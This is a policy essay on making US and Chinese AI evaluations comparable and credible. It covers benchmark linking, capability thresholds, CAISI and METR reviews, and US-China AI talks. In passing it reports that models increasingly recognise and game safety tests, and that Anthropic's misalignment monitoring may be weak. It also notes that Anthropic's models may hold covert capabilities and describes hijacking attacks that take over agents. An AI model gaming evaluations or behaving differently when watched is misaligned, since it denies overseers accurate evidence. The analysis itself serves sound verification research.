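Tests with different questions can still share a scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Ho and colleagues developed a method for this at Epoch AI, an American research group, with collaborators at Google DeepMind. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and connects them with this formula:

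probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The number a measures how sharply scores rise with ability. If a = 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

Suppose an American institute uses test A and a Chinese institute uses test B, with a = 1 for both. The American institute tests its country's model, X, the Chinese institute tests its country's model, Y, and both test a third model, M. Since only differences matter, they can set M's ability at zero.

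| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 50% | 73% | 0 |
| X | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| Y | Not tested | 50% | −1 |

M's ability equals the difficulty of test A and is one unit above the difficulty of test B, so B is one unit easier than A. X scored 27% on A, which puts its ability one unit below A's difficulty and therefore one unit below M's ability. Y scored 50% on B, which puts its ability level with B's difficulty, also one unit below M's ability. X and Y are therefore equally capable, although Y's score is nearly twice as high.

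Without M, the institutes could not have known this. Test B might have been three units easier than test A, which would put Y well below X, or two units harder, which would put Y well above X. The scores of 27% and 50% fit both possibilities equally well.

The example assumes that a is the same for both tests. If a were 2 for test B, M's 73% would put it only half a unit above B's difficulty, and Y would be half a unit below M instead of one. The institutes could check which value of a is closer by running a second shared model, N, on both tests. Suppose N scores 73% on test A, which puts it one unit above M. N should then score 88% on test B if a = 1 for that test, or 95% if a = 2.

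Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those did little to connect one test to another. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the researchers fixed both using the WinoGrande benchmark. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's index, which Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models, is an internal version.

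Ho and colleagues also found that abilities on their scale predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The predicted horizon doubled with every increase of about 0.19 units. Such conversions need care, because an error of only 0.1 units changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from index scores with data on how OpenAI and Google used AI for their own work. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

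### An open-weight model as the common reference

M would ideally be an open-weight model. American and Chinese institutes could each download it, confirm that their files were identical, and run it on their own computers. Each would then publish M's score on its secret test beside the scores of its country's models. Foreign analysts could place all the models on one scale, and neither side would have to reveal a question or admit visitors. A closed model is less suitable, because its owner can change it, withdraw it or refuse to let a rival government use it.

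Both institutes would have to run M in the same way. In the Network's pilot, the first Singaporean and American scores for the same model on GSM8K were 89.9% and 96.4%, a difference of 1.1 units when a = 1. If the institutes had used that model to link two tests, the error would have been larger than the gap between M and X.

Chance can also weaken the link. If test B has 100 questions, M's score of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 81%, so M could be from 0.6 to 1.4 units above B's difficulty. Any error in this figure shifts the estimates for all models tested on B in the same direction, much as the Nevada formula overstated every large Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk. Adding questions or more shared models would reduce this error, but testing more of the Chinese models would not.

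Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so they are harder to use with the most difficult tests. Suppose a leading closed model scores 50% on a test, and M is four units less capable. M should answer about 2 questions in 100 correctly. If it happened to answer 4 correctly, the test would seem 0.7 units easier than if it answered 2. The institutes could avoid this by adding a test of intermediate difficulty that both M and the closed model could take, but each extra step in the chain would add error.

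Using several open-weight models, some American and some Chinese, would be safer than relying on one. Neither country could then complain that its rival had built the common reference. The institutes would have to replace these models as AI improved, and run the old and new ones together for a while so that earlier results remained comparable with later ones.

### Where a linked scale misleads

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. With a = 1, a model three units above a test's difficulty scores about 95%, and one five units above it scores about 99%. On a 100-question test, that is a difference of four questions, which a few errors in the answer key could hide. Linking helps because testers can add harder tests while keeping the same scale. But Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which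 few models have yet done well.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions during training, and it does the most damage in a reference model. Suppose tests A and B are equally difficult and M would score 50% on both without contamination, but it has memorised the answers to 46% of the questions in B. It will get those right and half of the rest, for a total of 73%. B, the Chinese test, will then look one unit easier than it is, and Y will appear one unit less capable than M even if the two are equal. M's parameters are fixed once published, so both institutes can avoid this by writing new questions after its release and keeping them secret.

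Using a single number also means assuming that a more capable model is better at everything. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their method predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that required identifying places from images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. If a model with Claude's strengths were used to link a programming test to an image test, the programming test would look too easy, and other models' programming scores would count for too little.

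The choice of benchmarks also affects the ranking. Because the method uses a model's average score on each benchmark, splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition in which a benchmark is typically chosen "by a community of researchers" as a shared basis for comparing models. American and Chinese testers do not yet form such a community, and each side would have reason to favour subjects where its own models do well.

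Small differences on an index therefore deserve little weight. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other. On Anthropic's internal index, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so the three-point gap may be weak evidence of which model is better. The same doubt would arise if each government tested its own country's models more carefully than its rival's.

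Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as temperature does. Raising a score from 40% to 50% might take a major advance on one test and very little on another. Formulas that link tests do not solve this, because the size of their units depends on the benchmarks and the assumed shape of the curve. If Lewis is right, governments could often agree on which of two models was more capable, but not on how far apart they were or whether progress had sped up.

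Rivals would probably want to know whether progress had sped up, since a sudden acceleration could mean the other side was pulling ahead. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which AI began to improve twice as fast, and it usually detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so a suspicious government would need other evidence before it reacted.

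A general index is least useful for measuring a specific danger. Two models could have the same score even if one developer had removed research on dangerous viruses from its training data and the other had not. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks were probably weighted towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, so this difference might barely affect the score. Governments worried about biological weapons would do better to link virology tests to each other. They would have less data for this, because few institutes publish such scores, and the method predicts scores less accurately on benchmarks that few models have taken.

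### Levels described in words

Levels described in words avoid the problem of units, because the step from level 2 to level 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, describe five levels for each of nine human abilities, such as language, problem solving, social interaction and vision. Level 1 covers things that computers have long done well, and level 5 covers the full range of human ability. Experts decide which description fits current AI, and the first edition placed most leading systems at level 2 or 3.

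The indicators give a system separate levels for language and vision, so they can show unevenness that a single index would hide. But the levels are so broad that models released years apart may fall in the same one, and experts can disagree about borderline cases. None of the nine abilities is a danger in itself, so a government could not tell from a high level for problem solving whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

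AI companies' capability thresholds describe dangers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But companies give their thresholds different names, and sometimes use the same name for different things. The table compares frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

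| Developer | Label | Meaning for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | "High" | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI (2025) | "Critical" | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Critical capability level" | Gives people with modest resources enough help to raise the risk of mass harm |
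| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) | "Yellow line" | Gives early warning that a model is approaching a red line |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) | "Red line" | An unacceptable outcome, such as a large biological attack |

Google DeepMind's "critical" level is closer to OpenAI's "high" than to OpenAI's "critical". If Google DeepMind announced that a model was below its critical level for biological weapons, readers could infer that the company did not expect the model to give dangerous help to people with modest resources. The same announcement from OpenAI would not rule out such help, because a model can be "high" without being "critical". A Chinese official who translated both announcements correctly could still misinterpret one. The Shanghai labels are harder to convert because they also depend on conditions outside the model.

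People can also disagree about whether the evidence fits a description. If 10% of the novices in an uplift study could simulate the main steps of a biological attack without a model and 25% could with a model, one company might call the help "meaningful" and another might not.

Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold that Anthropic set for AI's effect on its own research. A model crosses it if overall progress in AI capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause. Early in November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's public report on the company and concluded that Anthropic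 had probably already crossed it. A rival government would have had less information than either Anthropic or Cotra.

OpenAI's 2025 framework set its "critical" level for AI research much higher. One way to reach it was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A laboratory progressing three times as fast as before could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

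Governments could make such labels more precise by tying them to a reference model. For example, they might agree to call a model "high" for biological weapons if it scored at least one unit above a named open-weight model on linked virology tests. American and Chinese testers could each apply that rule using their own secret questions. The governments would still need evidence, perhaps from trials with novices, that models above that threshold could help someone make a weapon.

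## Can a state believe test results that its rival reports or produces?

An agreed scale gives a score a clear meaning, but someone still has to run the test. A rival might test its own models and report the results, or a government might obtain its rival's models and test them itself. States may distrust both kinds of result, because the state running the test may make its own models look better or a competitor's look worse.

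### What a state's own report leaves open

Suppose the United States and China agree on one testing protocol, and each uses it on its own models. Either government could follow every written step and still mislead the other.

| What the reader cannot see | How the report could mislead |
|---|---|
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | Testers examine a cautious version, while the army uses another |
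| How hard the testers tried | They use the permitted tools but write careless prompts, so the model seems less dangerous |
| Whether the model saw the questions in training | It repeats memorised answers and seems more capable than it is |
| Which results the government left out | It publishes only the tests that went well |

A state would gain from testing its model half-heartedly if it wants the model to look safe, or from leaked test questions if it wants the model to look powerful.

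Even honest testers can get different results for the same model. When CAISI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, it used a maths prompt from the company that only asks the model to explain its answer, state it briefly and give its confidence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the maths scores were 5 to 10% lower without this prompt. CAISI also ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models, and warned that the developers' own online services might give different results.

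Omissions are hard to detect because every published figure can be true. Suppose a government runs 20 benchmarks on its own model and an equally good foreign one. Each model will score higher on about ten by luck. If the government publishes only the benchmarks on which its own model scored higher, readers will think it is clearly better.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that this has become almost as common in Chinese models as in American ones.

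### What a friendly reviewer could confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic left much in doubt, even though both organisations are American and Anthropic cooperated. Rival governments would face far worse conditions.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers had the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic removed from the public version, but they used no other evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review and did neither.

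Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. The official would also need to ask again after each new release, because newer models may be capable enough to pose a higher risk.

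Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

METR later got much better access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. The company gave them computers and desks. It cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, but it can remove confidential information.

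Anthropic used that right heavily in the next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Although METR had better access, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

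In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If experts who have seen the internal data can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rival government is very unlikely to be able to tell from a press release.

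The redactions would be a serious problem between rivals. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which used only its report, but it redacted most of the key evidence from the November review, which used its internal data and covered a more commercially sensitive subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic said it made the November cuts to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include Chinese companies, so an inspector from Beijing could expect to see less than METR did.

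In a March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also drew some confidence from the weeks in which the public had already been using the model. Rivals might not have this kind of evidence, because a model that an army keeps to itself has no record of public use.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of them. SE Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. These are fair reasons for caution, but METR has still criticized Anthropic's reporting. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

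### American tests of Chinese models

A government doesn't have to rely on its rival's reports if it can test the rival's models itself. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted in a letter to the Commerce Department. CAISI's tests cover much more than that. CAISI has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security, an American law and policy website.

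| Report | Chinese models | Main comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
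| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Well behind at hacking |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The September 2025 report used 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost all of them. GovConExec quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether the department had wanted that result.

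Later reports were less one-sided. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in material such as emails to take control of an agent, never succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI's unfavourable findings about Chinese models are more credible because it also published these results, which did not support Lutnick's argument.

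### Two months behind, or eight?

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them based on the results. The table gives some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
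|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming, public questions | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| PortBench | Programming, secret questions | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning, non-public questions | 46% | 63% | No result |

The two sides agreed on some results. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro also matched or beat Opus 4.6 in maths and science, but it fell behind on other tests, which DeepSeek had not reported.

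These scores do not show that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had memorised any answers. The model was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public programming test and 16 points behind on the secret one, PortBench. Training on the public questions could produce that pattern, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows it too, with gaps of 6 and 19 points. PortBench may separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than the public test does. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking test, whose questions are public.

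The size of the gap also depends on the weight given to each subject. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, counted for as much as the three maths benchmarks together. Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 percentage points in a simple average of all nine benchmarks, and by 7.7 if scores are first averaged within each subject, as CAISI's weights imply. CAISI used a statistical model rather than simple averages, but the weights would affect the model's results too. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

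Eight months is one defensible answer, but a Chinese institute could choose different weights in good faith and get a smaller number.

### The newest Chinese models

Z.AI said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 also scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 87% for Opus 4.8, so the shortfall was not limited to secret questions. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and token limits. Z.AI's condition about token use may also explain part of the difference.

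CAISI's comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on, and the Chinese models as downloaded, without added filters. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did. This result is useful to someone who plans to run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, but it reveals little about Z.AI's online service, which CAISI did not test. The biological test also did not check whether answers were right, only whether they were detailed.

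A second government took part in the assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. As TechInformed points out, the steps require different amounts of work, so Kimi K3 did not necessarily do 60% as much as the best American models.

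Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 40%, so the testers could be fairly sure that Kimi K3 was less reliable, but not how much less. The network had no active defenders. The agencies called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a few tests.

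GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, also changed, from 21.4% in CAISI's early July report to 24% in the joint assessment. The agencies did not explain the change, which is small but could decide whether a model passes if its score is close to the pass mark.

### Counting Communist Party talking points

CAISI also measures how far models agree with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Testers ask a set of questions in several languages and calculate the average share of party talking points that the model's answers support. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English in CAISI's report on the model. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate party narratives as the American ones. CAISI enlarged its set of questions between the two reports, so readers cannot compare their scores directly.

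The difference between the model's scores in Chinese and English is informative because the model and the topics are the same. Anyone with the questions could check it. But the score itself is much less suitable as a common measure, because one side chose which narratives to count. A Chinese institute could just as easily count how often American models repeat the State Department's positions.

China's content rules would also reward some of what CAISI's test penalises. If a user asks about a politically sensitive event and the model gives only the party's account, that answer would raise the model's CCP score on CAISI's test and might help the model satisfy a Chinese regulator. The two governments could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model even if both ran their tests without error.

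### How China has responded

Some Chinese responses question the Americans' motives more than their figures. When the magazine 文化纵横 published a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, its editors warned that the report did not represent objective facts and was part of an effort to persuade the American government to suppress China. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on another model's output. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". Having made it, the American government will struggle to present itself as a neutral judge of those companies' models.

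State media also use different numbers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the smallest on record. This does not necessarily contradict a lag of eight months, because the gap varies by benchmark. In CAISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME 2025 and 34 points behind on PortBench, so an editor in either country could choose an accurate figure that supports their story.

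Some American suspicions would remain whatever the test results. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Such differences are possible, but a Chinese developer cannot disprove them by passing more ordinary evaluations.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations test American models too. In a 2025 report, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that none of the models it tested from either country had crossed its red lines, though many had reached a yellow line for persuading or manipulating people. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests American, Chinese and European models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

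The Shanghai laboratory and CAISI have both tested DeepSeek models, but they answered different questions. In 2025 the laboratory found that no model had crossed its yellow-line threshold for cyberattacks, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking than American ones. These findings could both be right. The closest thing to a direct comparison is still CAISI's reproduction of scores that Chinese developers had published, which succeeded for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one science benchmark and for GLM-5.2 on that benchmark and a maths one.

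Chinese testers also have worse access to the most capable American models. CAISI measured the abilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' filters switched off. A foreign tester would normally have to use the public versions, whose refusals could make the models look less capable than they are.

### Ways to make results easier to check

Some possible remedies, such as secret test questions, already exist within one country or between allies. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation, an American non-profit, holds the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. NIST is also starting a programme that gives researchers a sequestered environment for evaluations. But Chinese officials cannot inspect PortBench to see whether it is fair, and would have little reason to trust CAISI.

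A third party that both governments trusted could hold the questions instead, though this is only a proposal. Before the test, the holder could publish a hash of the questions, a short string calculated from the file that contains them. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different string, so when the holder later retired and released the questions, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered them after seeing the scores. Closed models would still be difficult, because a question reaches the developer's computers as soon as a tester asks it. The questions would stay secret for longer only if the developer let the third party run the model on the third party's own machines.

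A state can repeat tests on a rival's open-weight models without a third party, as CAISI already does with Chinese models. CAISI has also published scores for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, including 49.5% on the hacking benchmark Cybench and 71.2% on the science benchmark GPQA. Shanghai AI Laboratory could download gpt-oss, run both benchmarks and compare the scores. Neither government would have to reveal anything new, and a mismatch would be easier to investigate than one on a secret test.

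This remedy covers only models whose developers release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Now that the weights are public, others can repeat those tests, but they would have to establish that the released model is the same as the hosted one. Most of the leading American models have no public weights, so for now this kind of checking works mainly for Chinese models.

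For closed models, foreign experts could watch the test or run it themselves on the developer's premises, as American and Soviet teams did with nuclear explosions in 1988. METR's staff at Anthropic are the nearest existing equivalent in AI. The United States and China have no such arrangement. If they tried one, they could start with what a witness needs to see: the model's identity, the settings and the unedited results. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to protect information useful to competitors, but a witness to a test would not need to know how the company had trained the model.

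Even a witness who watches a test cannot tell which model the developer will use the next day. Cryptography might help. The developer would publish a hash of the model's parameters, and the witness would confirm that the tested model matched it. Later, the developer could attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, showing that it came from a model with the same hash without revealing the parameters. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than producing the answer, so inspectors would probably ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If a developer secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

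Such proofs have only been proposed for use between governments. They would also have to cover the prompts and filters used with a model, since changing these can alter its behaviour without changing its parameters. Inspectors can only sample the answers they know about, so a laboratory could pass every check while running a second model on undeclared computers.

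## What have the United States and China agreed to define or test together?

By early December 2026, talks on AI between the United States and China had produced no published definition of an AI term and no announced plan for a joint test. The two countries had agreed to hold the talks, to warn each other of AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. American officials also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

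### From Geneva to Beijing

Bucknall and colleagues note that AI first became a topic for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023. In May 2024, officials from both countries met in Geneva for talks devoted to AI but issued no joint document. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology.

Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two also promised to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems, but the White House's summary of the meeting mentioned only human control over the decision. Suppose an AI system analyses radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles. The broader promise would forbid this system because it is part of nuclear command and control, while the narrower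 one would allow it because the president still decides whether to fire. If specialists who favour cooperation can read one sentence so differently from its published wording, a government looking for a violation could do the same.

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared their accounts of the meeting and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which let both presidents claim a success. That is often enough for a diplomatic slogan, but a test result would be of little use if each side could interpret it as it liked.

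### One agreement with two names

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The weekend before, their officials discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held one in Geneva. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

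The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews story, quotes the passages on AI from both. China's wording also appears in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | American text | Chinese text |
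|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

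The dates differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the talks before the summit as the first.

The two governments differ much more obviously in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China's own text uses "AI" throughout. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech about the "SI" dialogue. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report on the speech for China's state news agency,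 Xinhua, describes it as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Read that way, the American text would create a warning channel for systems that do not yet exist, and it would not cover a hacking agent built on one of today's models. Nobody in either government seems to read it that way. The two names cause little trouble for now because everyone knows that they differ and roughly why. They would cause more trouble in a binding agreement. A promise to test "all SI models before release" could cover every chatbot or none, so negotiators would have to define the systems they meant.

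"Incident" is harder to handle because it appears in both texts. Officials who see the same word in each have less reason to ask whether the two sides mean the same thing by it, as happened with "strategic stability" in May.

China's text is more exact on other subjects. It specifies $30 billion for reciprocal tariff cuts and names the American zoo that will receive two pandas. The passage on AI has no figures and no list of dangers. It may be too early to expect such detail on AI, whereas trade officials on both sides have been measuring tariffs for decades.

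### Limits on both sides

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported talks with China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

This position allows the two governments to write a test protocol together, since they could do so without giving any organisation power over them. A permanent international body that held secret test questions or inspected laboratories would be harder to reconcile with it. A two-state arrangement would fit American policy better, but it would have no neutral party to settle a dispute over a score.

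China has spoken more warmly about the talks. Its government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September meeting, Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither remark commits China to disclose anything.

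Xi's emphasis on misuse also differs from the American proposal on national security. An AI agent that attacked a power station without being told to would threaten national security, but this would not be misuse, because no person intended the harm. A fraud gang that used AI to imitate its victims' relatives would be misusing AI, though few officials would warn a foreign government about it.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

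Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

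This is the closest either government has come to the subject of common tests, but it is still not very close. To "expect" an exchange is weaker than agreeing to one, and an exchange of practices would leave each country free to keep its own. American officials might explain how many attempts they give a model at each task, and Chinese officials might explain how they choose forbidden topics, but neither side would have to change anything. Even so, each would be better able to interpret the other's next announcement. Much of this material is already public, including the Network's guidance and China's AI Safety Governance Framework, so the meetings would be most useful if the testers explained how they apply such documents.

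Bessent described the warning channel as one for "serious" incidents, a word that appears in neither September text. That limit would keep out trivial reports, but someone still has to decide which incidents are serious.

He told the same audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Trump had been more reluctant in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

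Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a minor financial news site, and its summary does not list the guardrails. It also reports that the presidents discussed superintelligence with great interest but, by Trump's account, did not discuss a specific definition. Since his administration uses the term for all AI, it is unclear whether they meant current chatbots or machines that would surpass humans. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

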